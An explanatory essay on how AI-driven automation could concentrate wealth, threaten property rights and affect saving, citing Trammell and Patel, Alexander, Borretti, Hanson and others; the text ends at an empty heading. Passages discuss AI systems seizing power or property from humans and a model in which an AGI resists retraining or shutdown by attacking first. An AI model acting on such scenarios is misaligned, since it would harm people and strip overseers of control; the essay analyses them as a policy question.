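Trammell and Patel offer the last figure as a plausible level and don't derive it from a model. They reason that if everyone held the same mix of assets, income inequality would rise to the level of wealth inequality, about 0.75. (They first gave 0.83 for wealth, and corrected it in January 2026.) But people own different things. The richest 1% of American households hold 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% hold 39%, the next 40% hold 6%, and the poorer half hold 1%. As of 2022, 42% of Americans had no shares. About a quarter have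 no wealth or owe more than they own.

For the poorer half of Americans, about half of wealth is property, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house almost the worst asset to own in an automated economy, because it does nothing to produce chips, robots or energy. They point out that the price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of a house's value comes from the building or from being near other people. They may be right about houses as investments, but a retired couple who own their home outright have already secured a place to live, whatever happens to its price.

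Recent gains have followed this pattern of ownership. American household wealth rose by about $21 trillion between early 2024 and early 2026, and directly held shares accounted for half of the rise (Fortune, 2026). The top 20% of earners own 87% of directly held shares and funds. If gains were proportional to holdings, these earners received about $9 trillion from shares alone. *The New Inequality* (Krugman, 2026) cites reporting that wages have been falling as a share of national income while corporate profits have been rising, though none of this proves that AI is the cause.

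High earners aren't necessarily large owners either. *Homoploutia* (Berman and Milanovic, 2023) found that 30% of Americans in the top tenth by income from capital are also in the top tenth by income from work, up from 10% in 1950. Since the two groups are the same size, about 70% of the best-paid American workers are not among the largest earners from capital. The overlap is smaller in Mexico, where people in both groups make up less than 1% of the population, compared with 3% in the United States (Milanović, 2026, *The End Of Upward Mobility*). A well-paid lawyer outside the top tenth by income from capital would lose most of her advantage if her salary disappeared.

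### How small differences compound

Suppose that two people each own $100,000 and earn a return of 20% a year. The first reinvests 90% of her income from capital, so her fortune grows by 18% a year. The second reinvests half, so his grows by 10%. After 30 years, the ratio between them is

(1.18 ÷ 1.10)³⁰ ≈ 8.2

She has about $14.3 million and he has about $1.7 million. He spends $10,000 in the first year and she spends only $2,000, but after about 23 years she spends more than he does. He isn't poor, but if the whole economy has grown by 18% a year, his share of it has shrunk to about an eighth of what it was.

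Differences in returns compound in the same way. If both people reinvested 90% but she earned 25% and he earned 20%, she would be three times as rich as him after 30 years. Trammell and Patel expect such differences to persist because the fastest-growing companies are often private, and private companies usually take money only from founders, early employees and large investors. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19%. AI could narrow the gap by making it cheaper to value such firms or to pool small savings, but Trammell and Patel doubt that it would close completely.

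Someone who starts with nothing still has nothing after 30 years at any rate of return, unless she receives a transfer she can invest. How early she invested it would then matter a great deal. Alexander imagines a basic income of $50,000 in a year when capital grows a thousandfold. A person who invested half of it would begin the next year with $25 million, while a friend who spent it all would begin with another $50,000.

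Today, young people catch up with their elders by saving from their wages. Without wages, a child's wealth would depend on how much her parents owned, how many children they had, and how much they passed on. Large families have often broken up large fortunes. If a tycoon and each of his children have four heirs, every grandchild gets a sixteenth of the fortune. Alexander doubts that this would do much to spread wealth, because some rich families would have few children. Trammell and Patel expect families to rely more on trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital, since a family that spent its money could almost never earn it back.

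### The "permanent underclass"

By 2026 "permanent underclass" was a popular name for people who would be stuck at the bottom of such an economy. Americans first used the phrase in the 1960s for factory workers whom post-war automation had left behind, according to a *New York Times* essay by the journalist Jasmine Sun, which 格隆 (2026) summarises in *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念*. In the 1980s "underclass" had a harsher meaning. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* quotes Isabel Sawhill, who in 1989 named violent crime, drug abuse, illiteracy and joblessness as the hallmarks of the underclass, and used the term for people who lived on benefits although they could work.

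The phrase "permanent underclass" came back in San Francisco as a kind of joke. A popular meme told people they had a certain number of months to escape it, and each person filled in the time they thought was left until AGI. According to City Journal, the heads of AI companies then took up the idea. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that AI could leave people of lower cognitive ability in an "unemployed or very-low-wage 'underclass'".

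In *notes on AI, labor, and China*, Sun recounts interviewing more than 50 researchers, economists and policy experts for her essay. The essay appeared on 30 April 2026 and opens by saying that most people she knows in the industry think "the median person is screwed", according to the extract in New Savanna's *The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse* (2026). Her interviewees were gloomier in private than when she was recording. This fear may also affect what they do. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Sun, lists the wish to escape a permanent underclass among AI researchers' reasons for building the technology.

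Al Bayan's *هل يسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي في ظهور "طبقة اجتماعية" جديدة؟* (2026) suggests that people who lose their jobs become a permanent underclass when they pass the loss on to their children, because the family can no longer pay for good schooling, health care and housing. In Laine's scenario, the children would need capital to get out, because nobody would pay for what they had learned, however good their education.

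Some critics think this idea is too pessimistic. Kantrowitz (2026) argues in *A Permanent AI-Driven Underclass?* that if AI is powerful enough to make its owners rich, it's also powerful enough for other people with ideas to use. This is a good objection as long as people's ideas add something that AI lacks. A woman who knows what the farmers in her valley need could use AI to build a business she could never have afforded to staff. But under full automation, a large investor's AI systems would come up with the same business and have more compute to run it.

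The Chinese commentary questions whether the rich should feel safe. European aristocrats seemed secure before the First World War. A few decades earlier, some 7,000 families had owned about 80% of the land in Britain. AI is also destroying capital. Chegg, an American company that helps students with homework, has lost more than 99.5% of its peak market value. These examples are a good reason to doubt that today's richest people will stay the richest, but Chegg's collapse did not help people who owned no shares in any company.

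### Would hundredfold growth make everyone rich?

Alexander attacked the meme in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He thinks the people spreading it are anxious, well-off Silicon Valley workers who fear that only billionaires will enjoy the future. He argues that even if a small group ended up owning everything, its charity would make everyone else extremely rich. He jokes that the worst such outcome would be owning a habitable moon in one of Amodei's galaxies, which is where the title comes from.

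Alexander explained the calculation in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. If AI never makes human labour obsolete, there is no permanent underclass, at least for that reason. If it does and the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. People with no savings would need transfers, but these could be a tiny share of total output. After hundredfold growth, 1% of output would equal everything the economy produces today. After millionfold growth, 0.0001% would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, so he expects the world to reach these targets easily.

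The arithmetic is correct, but the $2.5 million assumes that a small investor's shares grow as fast as the economy. If private companies captured most of the growth and publicly traded ones fell to half their former share of the total, the investor would have about $1.25 million. She would still be rich by today's standards unless necessities had become much more expensive.

A shareholder who lost her wage could gain from growth and still lose something, depending on what she cares about. For example, suppose a nurse earns $60,000, the average income, and owns $25,000 in shares. After hundredfold growth, she has no wage, but her shares are worth $2.5 million. At a return of 20%, she can spend $500,000 a year, over eight times what she earned before. But the average income is now $6 million, twelve times hers, so richer people could outbid her for a house by the lake.

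The nurse has suffered relative but not absolute disempowerment. Alexander mostly considers her absolute position. He accepts that inequality could be permanent, and that it might annoy some people if a neighbour always had "a 20% bigger moon", but he thinks that increasing one's wealth from six digits to eight before the transition would buy little more than pride. Laine mostly considers relative position. He is troubled by the prospect of a society in which nobody outside the ruling class can change anything, and wrote that with strong enough AI the danger isn't a lack of material comfort. The two agree more than the tone of the debate suggests, since Alexander also calls rule by a few people a serious concern. He thinks the right response is to fight it, and that getting somewhat richer is no defence.

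They do disagree about the facts on transfers. Alexander takes comfort from the 27% that Americans redistribute now. But if governments are generous largely because they need their citizens, as Laine argues, that figure is weak evidence that even 1% would continue. Alexander replies that the required amount is so small that a few generous billionaires could provide it, and that voters might become much keener on taxing the rich if the rich were immortal and didn't work. Trammell and Patel also think redistribution could become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need high rewards to encourage people to work hard.

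### The years before the growth

At the 18% annual growth that Korinek and Suh's simulations reach after full automation, the economy would take about 28 years to grow a hundredfold. If output doubled every year, it would take less than seven. In their "aggressive AGI" scenario, wages collapse after about three years, so most people would lose much of their income long before the economy had grown that much.

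A person who has to live on her savings can't leave them to grow. If she spends $30,000 a year, savings of $25,000 would last less than a year, even with a 20% return. She would need $150,000 to live on that return alone. The quarter of Americans who have no wealth would depend on family, charity or the government from the first month.

Alexander admits that workers in the first industries affected "may have a very bad time" before the growth arrives. He thinks this could happen to very many people and outlast their money, and he agrees that it's worth having savings for it. He objects only to calling these people a *permanent* underclass, because their suffering would be temporary. But a family that sells its shares to pay the rent before the boom arrives would have none left to benefit from it, so without later transfers, a temporary loss of income would have permanent effects.

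### People outside rich countries

Alexander's figures for charity and government transfers are for the United States, where most government transfers go to the country's own residents. After hundredfold growth, 1% of world output could give everyone on Earth today's average world income, but only if a lot of the money crossed borders.

Poor countries would also lose their best way of getting richer by themselves. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to poor countries' large supply of underused labour, which becomes much more productive when a country imports machines and know-how. Suppose average income is $60,000 in a rich country and $6,000 in a poor one. If they grow by 2% and 5% a year, the poor country catches up in about 80 years. Once machines can replace labour, a large workforce is no longer an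 advantage, and each country's income per person stays roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. If both countries grew by 18% a year, the gap would still be ten to one after 80 years.

Natural resources would help a few places. American companies are already building data centres in the Gulf states because of their oil. But natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. Emigration might also become harder. Laine points out that rich countries accept immigrants largely because their work is useful, and expects country of birth to matter even more than it does now.

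He also calculated how much American billionaires' wealth would have to grow for charity to fill the gap. If they gave 1% of it to people abroad, their wealth would have to double about 16 times, or grow roughly 70,000-fold, before the gift came to $500,000 for every person on Earth. That would take eight years if their wealth doubled every six months, or 67 years if it grew 18% a year.

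## Would property rights survive?

A share in a company is an entry in a register, which gives its owner an income because managers pay dividends and a court would make them pay if they refused. People do this work today, and most of them own property themselves. If AI systems managed the companies, drafted the judgments and did the policing, shareholders would depend on those systems, or on whoever commanded them, to keep paying them even though they contributed nothing. Investors could become enormously rich after full automation, but only for as long as those payments continued.

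### Ways to lose an investment

Suppose a retired bus driver has $500,000 in shares and bonds and lives on the $20,000 a year they pay. He could lose his livelihood in several ways, most of them legal.

| What goes wrong | What happens to the bus driver | Does anyone break the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | A government or an AI system takes his shares | Not if the government changes the law first |
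| Dilution | He keeps every share, but new firms that he can't invest in earn most of the profits | No |
| Inflation | His bonds pay the same amount, but it buys half as much | No |
| Fraud | Someone transfers his shares or strips the company of its assets | Yes |
| Rising prices of land and energy | His income doubles, but his rent, heating and food cost three times as much | No |

A man who earns $20,000 and spends $12,000 on necessities has $8,000 left over. If his income doubles to $40,000 but necessities triple in price to $36,000, he has only $4,000 left. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Robin Hanson calls this being outbid by the rich. He points out that the problem gets worse if newcomers want the same things as you, such as a house with a sea view. An AI system that wants cheap electricity could therefore leave people worse off than one that wants things people have little use for.

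Fraud could become much more common, because AI could make it harder for owners to know what they own. Suppose a company's AI system writes a 4,000-page merger agreement that moves the best patents to a firm the managers own. The law probably forbids this, but a small shareholder has to find out before she can sue, and anyone who can fake documents, voices and news reports can keep her from finding out. Something similar happened to the Osage of Oklahoma in the 1920s. The law recognised each enrolled member's share of the tribe's oil income, but Congress required many Osage to have guardians, mostly white businessmen and lawyers, who managed the money for them. Some guardians stole it, and at least two dozen Osage were murdered, in several cases for their shares.

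### Owners as a fading aristocracy

In 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that human owners would probably lose their dominance even if nobody robbed them. He compared them to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government when canals, railways and factories needed huge investments, yet others ended up owning most of the new economy.

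Millidge gives several reasons. The new wealth came from factories, and owning farmland was no great advantage in building them. Much of the growth was in new firms, whose founders often started with a small loan and reinvested the profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy a stake. Landowners also had trouble charging industrialists what their sites were worth. A landlord knew what a field could yield and could set the rent to take nearly all of the surplus, but he didn't know what a cotton mill would earn. Human investors could know just as little about a company that AI systems had founded in a new industry. Even if the investors owned the shares, the company's managers would know far more about the business and make the real decisions.

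Small losses would then compound. Suppose that each time the economy doubles, a tenth of humans' share of it passes to AI systems. Humans own 90% after one doubling, 81% after two, and less than half after seven. By then the economy has grown 128-fold, so humans are about 61 times as rich as they were. If only 1% passed to AI systems each time, humans would keep more than half for 68 doublings. Millidge expects this kind of relative disempowerment, over decades or even centuries, and thinks most people could live better than they do now. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses his comparison to describe a future its author would welcome, in which humans and AI systems peacefully share power.

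The argument depends on three premises: much of the growth happens in new firms, human owners can't invest in all of them, and AI systems can keep what they earn. The last is the most doubtful. AI systems can't own anything today, so profits that one human investor misses go to another. Dilution would then mostly benefit founders and insiders, as Trammell and Patel expect. Millidge's own remedy is to prevent people from building AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without human direction. He sees little commercial reason to build them, since a firm would rather have a system that does what it's told.

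### Would a government spare its billionaires?

Fernando Borretti is much gloomier in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (June 2026). He assumes that AI can do all mental and physical work at least as well as people, and more cheaply, though he admits he can't prove this will happen. He pictures the resulting economy as a pyramid, with machines doing the work at the bottom, the state and its monopoly on force at the top, and a thin layer of very rich shareholders in between. Unlike the old aristocrats, who at least provided the army with officers, these shareholders do nothing that either the state or the machines need.

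Then a war breaks out and the government wants their factories. The owners sue, but they have no army, and the people whom AI has put out of work have no reason to defend them. The government takes the shares. The AI system that runs the arms manufacturer Raytheon goes on building missiles under the company's new directors, who are generals and members of Congress.

Borretti's most important premise is that the government would lose nothing by seizing property. In the past, states that respected property did better than states that didn't, because people work and invest less if they expect to be robbed. An obedient AI system, however, would work just as hard for its new owner. Borretti also assumes that rich people have little political power of their own, and calls this assumption the crux of the disagreement.

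He thinks the politicians who took the billionaires' shares would lose control next. An AI system could organise a counter-attack before anyone had woken the president. If states compete fiercely enough, those that let machines decide will defeat the others, until the remaining human leaders are ceremonial.

The World Wars suggest that even a desperate government may prefer taxes to confiscation. The top rate of American income tax reached 94% in 1944, but most factories stayed in private hands. Borretti could reply that the government still needed the people who ran the factories. But his premise fits a fully automated economy much better than the years before it. While a government still needed people to finance data centres, investors who expected it to seize them would build in another country.

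Borretti's argument is also mainly about billionaires. A government could take a billionaire's shares and leave a bus driver's alone, and as long as elections matter, it has a good reason to do so, because there are many more bus drivers. It could even hand the confiscated shares out to its citizens. Legislatures have already limited working hours, taxed inheritances and forced companies to pay for injuries, often despite fierce opposition from owners. Borretti may be right that shares wouldn't save the rich, but it doesn't follow that everyone else would be helpless. That depends on whether voters keep control of the state, which is a separate question from whether property rights survive.

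### One law for humans and machines

Hanson has argued for years that people should worry less about the values of future machines and more about the law. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares choosing which robots to build to choosing a country to retire to. A pensioner abroad needs low prices and neighbours who respect her property, but those neighbours don't need to share her opinions. If robots settled disputes with humans under the same law they used among themselves, Hanson thought, humans could have "a long and prosperous future" on their savings.

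Hanson doesn't rely on the robots' kindness. In *Retiring Humans*, he describes speaking to about 70 retired people, many of whom thought that only empathy stops younger people from killing pensioners and taking their money. Hanson thinks there are economic reasons too. Guive Assadi explains one in *The case for AI property rights*. If a group of AI systems robbed humans, each member would have to wonder whether it would be next, and others would work and invest less. He uses Alaska as an example. Its wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it, and he thinks fear of setting a precedent is a large part of why they don't.

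Property rights could survive even if humans were no longer useful. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi says that people could live entirely on income from property and AI systems would still leave them alone, because expropriation might damage capital markets in general. This contradicts Borretti's premise that confiscation has no downside. But Assadi is describing AI systems that have property of their own to lose, while Borretti is describing machines that obey whoever is in charge and have nothing to fear from a seizure because they own nothing.

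One weakness is that the AI systems might be able to rob humans without alarming one another. A reader of *Retiring Humans* objected that the line between machines and people is an obvious one for machines to coordinate around. No AI system would fear a rule of taking only from humans. Hanson's advice in *Seek Peace, Not Values* seems designed to prevent this. He recommends that humans and machines live among each other and use the same institutions, with as few rules as possible that treat them differently, so that many alliances include both.

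*Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that law protects the weak only while a majority, weighted by power, remains committed to it. That commitment might last if it comes from incentives that any intelligent agent would have, but machines may not share it if it comes from human empathy or conformism. The argument that law would protect humans also assumes several AI systems that are wary of one another, because a single system without rivals would have no reason to fear setting a precedent that could be used against it.

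According to Econlib (2016), Hanson's reassurance about human retirees is much weaker than it looks. His own scenario gives a reason for doubt. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says that ems, the software copies of human brains in his imagined economy, typically run at 1,000 times human speed, and that their era may last only a year or two. To protect human retirees for even that year or two, a legal order would have to last one or two thousand years as ems experience it, which is longer than most human legal systems have lasted.

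### Paying AI systems to keep the peace

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes protecting humans by changing the law to increase the benefits of peace between humans and AGIs. The law would let AGIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. Companies already have these rights, and the proposal doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

Under present law, an AGI belongs to the company that built it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company has good reason to retrain it or switch it off. The AGI has reason to prevent that, and each side has reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein use made-up payoffs to illustrate the problem.

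| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000 each. If neither attacked, each would get 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A contract not to attack wouldn't solve it, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce the contract. A human promise not to switch off AI systems isn't very credible either, because keeping it has drawbacks for humans, and they might break it once they felt strong enough.

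Small contracts are easier to enforce. People could give an AI system some computing time for its own purposes, and it could design a vaccine in return. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each has gained over 5,000, more than it could get from a successful attack, and they can keep trading. But each side would still do better to attack if it expected the other to. Salib and Goldstein therefore hope that passing the law would itself signal that humans intend to cooperate.

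The paper leaves out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and says that including it would generally just require more trades. That isn't always true. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, and attacking is the better choice. A 0.1% chance at each trade that humans will have nothing more to offer has the same effect. The model works only if both sides are very patient and expect to stay useful, or if the gains from trade grow fast enough to offset these effects.

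Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with one another have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results support the idea that trade promotes peace, but in neither case was one group better than the other at everything, as an AGI might be compared with humans.

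Salib and Goldstein's proposal requires humans to have something to sell, and they accept that it fails if human labour becomes worthless to AI systems. They think this depends heavily on which resource AI systems are short of. An AI system that lacked computer chips might hire people to look after its servers, because people don't need chips to live. If it lacked energy instead, feeding those people would use up what it needed most, giving it an incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. The incentive to cooperate would also disappear if an AI system could win a war while losing almost nothing.

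Peace wouldn't guarantee people a large share either. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any settlement that gave each more than that. If the AI side had a 90% chance of winning, it could expect 72% from a war and humans only 8%. A peaceful settlement could then leave humans with anything from 8% to 28%.

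The proposal also makes Millidge's worry more realistic, because AI systems with property rights could save and invest. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these rights would let AI systems become rich and powerful, but expect the incentives for peace to last surprisingly long. They would deny AI systems any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their abilities private. Millidge gives similar advice on copying, but would also bar AI systems from becoming independent traders.

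### Britain's landowners

Millidge's main example is British landowners, but they declined later than his argument suggests. In the 1870s, a century after James Watt's improved steam engine came into commercial use, some 7,000 families still owned about four-fifths of the land, and aristocrats still filled most cabinets. Then railways and steamships brought cheap grain from America. The price of British wheat fell from about 57 shillings a quarter (a measure of volume) in 1877 to about 23 shillings in 1894, and farm rents fell too.

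Parliament added to the landowners' troubles with a new estate duty in 1894. Its top rate rose from 8% to 40% in 1919 and 80% in 1949. In 1911 the House of Lords, where the great landowners sat, lost its veto over budgets. Many families sold land to pay their taxes and debts. Yet courts upheld their titles throughout, nobody drove them out of the country, and some of them stayed very rich. The Grosvenors, for example, happened to own fields on the edge of London that became Mayfair and Belgravia.

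The aristocrats' decline fits Millidge's claim that owners can lose their dominance without any breakdown in the law. It also supports the view that law doesn't merely serve owners, since Parliament, which landowners had once controlled, taxed them heavily after more people won the vote. But the comparison with full automation fails in three ways. The new voters were also workers and soldiers whom the country needed. Aristocrats lost ground partly because farmland became less valuable, while AI systems might make land and energy more valuable. And a duke's younger son could become a banker, whereas people after full automation couldn't earn their way into the new economy.

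### Japan's samurai

Most samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, lived on rice stipends from their lords. After the revolution of 1868, the new government took over the stipends, which made up roughly a third of its spending. In 1873 it introduced conscription, and farmers' sons with rifles began doing the work it was still paying the samurai to do.

In 1876 Japan's government replaced the stipends of lords and samurai with bonds. The largest stipends became bonds worth five years' income that paid 5% interest, so the grandest lords received a quarter of their old income each year. The smallest became bonds worth 14 years' income that paid 7%, so the poorest samurai received almost all of theirs (98%), although earlier reforms had already cut many stipends. About 262,000 lower-ranking samurai received bonds averaging about 415 yen, which paid about 29 yen a year.

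Inflation caused much of the remaining damage. In 1877 tens of thousands of samurai rebelled, and the government printed money to pay for the war in which its conscript army defeated them. A koku of rice, roughly what an adult ate in a year, rose from about 5 yen in 1877 to over 10 yen in 1880. The government still paid every yen it had promised, but the interest on an average holding, which could buy enough rice for five people before the rise, could now feed fewer than three.

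This is better evidence for Borretti than the British case. A state stopped needing a class of people and got rid of its obligations to them within a few years, even though former samurai ran the government. When some samurai rebelled, the soldiers who had replaced them won. However, the samurai lived on stipends from the state, so they were more like people who live on a government dividend than like shareholders, who own part of a business. Many samurai also found new work as officials, teachers or policemen, an option that people replaced by AI would not have.

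### The Cherokee

The Cherokee of the south-eastern United States did much of what Hanson recommends. They traded with their neighbours, and in 1827 they adopted a written constitution modelled on the American one. When Georgia claimed authority over their land, they turned to the American courts. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force there.

Georgia ignored the ruling and gave Cherokee land to settlers by lottery. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee, without the authority of their government, signed a treaty that gave up all the remaining eastern land for $5 million and territory in the west. More than 15,000 people signed a petition against the treaty, but the Senate ratified it by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers began forcing about 16,000 Cherokee to leave. By a common estimate, some 4,000 of them died.

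The case is a serious problem for the idea that nobody dares set a precedent for taking property. Settlers took the land and still trusted their own deeds, because everyone understood that the rule applied only to Indians. Trade didn't prevent the seizure either. The settlers wanted the land and the gold on it, and they expected to gain more by taking it than by trading with its owners.

But the Cherokee held their land in common, under a separate government, and few settlers stood to lose anything if that title failed. Humans would enter an AI economy owning shares in the same companies as everyone else, recorded in the same registers. If AI systems also held those shares, they would find it harder to cancel humans' claims without casting doubt on their own. People would lose that protection if a government moved their wealth into a special fund for humans, however generous the fund was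 at first.

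## Should a person save, spend or invest differently?

Savings help a person only if she still owns them when she needs them, and nobody can guarantee that she will. People who expect AGI soon give conflicting financial advice. Some tell their readers to save more than usual, while the richest man in the world says saving for retirement is pointless.

### What the guides recommend

Benjamin Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, recommends building large savings because he expects wages to collapse and people to need something else to live on. He also suggests investments that would gain from an AI boom, and thinks long-term, fixed-rate debt could be profitable in one. He intends these steps to be worthwhile even if AGI is far away.

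In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tells readers who fear that AI may kill everyone that they should still save nearly as much as they otherwise would. He argues that the future might be ordinary, and that people who haven't prepared for it will start worrying long before it arrives. He mentions the RAND Corporation employees who planned American nuclear strategy during the Cold War and didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they expected to die first in a war that never came.

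Mowshowitz prefers to talk about building up assets rather than saving for retirement, since money could be very useful in some strange futures too. Even a retirement account is less restrictive than it seems, because an American can empty one early in about a week by paying a 10% penalty plus the tax due. Mowshowitz accepts a small shift towards the present, such as doing sooner the things one most wants to do. But he thinks a larger shift would fail, because living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month and then feels empty.

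Elon Musk gave the opposite advice on a podcast in January 2026: "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years," because "it won't matter" (Fortune, 2026). In the longer quotation in HousingWire, he says saving will be irrelevant if the things he and his host had been predicting come true, including an economy of abundance and a "universal high income". In June, SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time and Musk became the first trillionaire, after weeks of repeating that money would one day not matter (Rogelberg, 2026). The economics columnist Allison Schrager (2026) replies in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* that even AI can't suspend the basic laws of economics, though she expects it to make Americans richer and has bet on that through an index fund, which holds shares in many companies.

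Musk predicts both how much the economy will produce and who will get it, and he could be right about the first but wrong about the second. Whether saving turns out to have been the right choice therefore depends on which future arrives, and a person has to decide before she knows.

### A choice about $10,000

Suppose a woman lives on $50,000 a year, already has some savings, and has $10,000 to spare. She can spend it on travel over the next few years, or save it. Economists usually assume that money has declining marginal utility, meaning that an extra dollar does less for people the more they have. In a common version, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what a person lives on. If a dollar is worth 1 point at $50,000 a year, it is worth 2 points at $25,000 and 0.05 points at $1 million.

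Travelling now gives her about 10,000 points, whatever happens later. The table shows what saving gives her instead. The probabilities and amounts are invented, and someone else could reasonably choose very different ones. All amounts are in today's prices, and she eventually spends her savings over ten years.

| Outcome | Probability | Her $10,000 becomes | What she lives on otherwise | Points if it happens | Points × probability |
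|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 50% | $15,000 | $75,000 a year | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Boom with property but no transfers | 15% | $100,000 | $25,000 a year | 168,000 | 25,200 |
| Boom with generous transfers | 20% | $100,000 | $1 million a year | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Loss of property or life | 15% | Nothing she can use | – | 0 | 0 |

Saving is worth about 31,200 points on average, three times as much as travelling. About four-fifths of that value comes from the boom without transfers, in which she no longer earns a wage and lives on her earlier savings. The extra $100,000 gives her $10,000 a year for ten years. The first of those dollars are worth 2 points each and the last about 1.4. At Korinek and Suh's 18% a year, tenfold growth would take about 14 years.

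If a person has already saved enough for a normal retirement, extra savings will make little difference to her if growth is ordinary. Saving more would only break even, because her income would rise as fast as her savings.

If she later receives generous transfers or loses everything, she would have done better to take the trip now. This supports the popular argument that money will matter less if AI goes well, and that she may not be alive to spend it if AI goes badly. Musk's advice fits a boom with generous transfers, and he is probably right that a person with a universal high income wouldn't miss $10,000. But neither argument covers a boom in which she receives no transfers.

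Her result depends heavily on two of the invented numbers. Travelling would be better if she thought the boom without transfers had less than about a 2.4% chance and losing everything was correspondingly more likely. It would also be slightly better if her savings didn't grow at all during that boom, because saving would then be worth about 8,900 points on average.

The answer also depends on a person's wealth and goals. Someone who already has $2 million invested would be rich in either boom, so another $10,000 would hardly matter to him. Someone who wants a large share of the future economy, and not just a comfortable life, might care about the number of dollars itself. For her, the boom with generous transfers matters most, because it is more likely than the boom without them and her savings grow just as much.

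### Why growth or catastrophe should raise interest rates

If most people expected to be ten times richer in ten years, many would want to borrow against that money and spend it now. They couldn't all borrow, because every loan needs a lender, so interest rates would rise until enough people agreed to lend. People who expected to die soon would also see little point in saving, so borrowers would have to offer them higher rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, concluded that an approaching AGI should raise long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) whether people expect it to enrich them or kill them.

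A standard formula gives an idea of the size:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of catastrophe + θ × expected growth

Here θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With θ at 1, as in the $10,000 example, the real rate is 3% if impatience adds 1% and people expect ordinary growth of 2%. If they expect growth of 18%, the rate is 19%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction with ordinary growth would make it 8%. Uncertainty about future earnings lowers the rate, because people save more as a precaution.

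In 2023, real interest rates for loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and colleagues inferred that either AGI was probably decades away or financial markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. The efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know, favours the first explanation, because investors who expected AGI sooner could have bet on rising rates and pushed rates up. But someone who expects AI to kill everyone has little reason to make that bet, since they might not live to spend the profit.

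The formula also treats everybody as one average person, and two models by the economist Caleb Maresca show how much that matters. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to build wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without that competition. His 2026 paper finds almost the reverse, with the rate on safe loans falling to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

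*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) describes how AI could shift wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. An office worker who reads that the economy will grow by 11% a year and that software will take his job would buy something safe rather than borrow against higher future income.

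### Bonds, shares and mortgages

If long-term interest rates did rise sharply, people who already owned long-term bonds would lose. Suppose a man pays $10,000 for a 30-year bond with 3% interest, and market rates then rise to 6%. Nobody will pay $10,000 for his $300 a year when a new bond pays $600, so the price falls to about $5,900. If he keeps the bond, he still receives every payment, but he continues to earn only 3%. A one-year bond would lose little value, and he could soon reinvest the money at the higher rate. American bondholders had a milder loss in 2026. The yield on 30-year government bonds rose from 4.632% on 27 February to 5.664% on 5 October, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). A bond bought at the February yield would have lost about 15% of its market value.

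With shares, two effects pull in opposite directions. Rapid growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those future profits worth less today. In a simple model, a share's price is

price = next year's dividend ÷ (required return − growth of the dividend)

Trammell and Patel expect the dividends of a broad index fund to rise under full automation, but warn that share prices may fall, because the return investors require could rise by more than growth does. For example, a share that pays $4 a year, with a required return of 6% and growth of 2%, costs $100. If AI raises growth to 5% and the required return to 10%, the price falls to $80, even though the dividends will grow faster. A shareholder would do well if she can wait, but not if she has lost her job and has to sell that year.

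Borrowers with a fixed-rate mortgage would gain from the rise in interest rates. A couple who borrow $200,000 for 30 years at 6% pay about $1,200 a month. If rates then rise to 12%, a new borrower would pay about $2,060 for the same loan, while the couple would still pay $1,200 and the lender would bear the loss. This helps to explain Todd's interest in long fixed-rate debt. Borrowers whose mortgage rate changes every few years, as is common outside the United States, wouldn't get this benefit, and the couple would still owe the $1,200 if they lost their wages.

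### What markets show now

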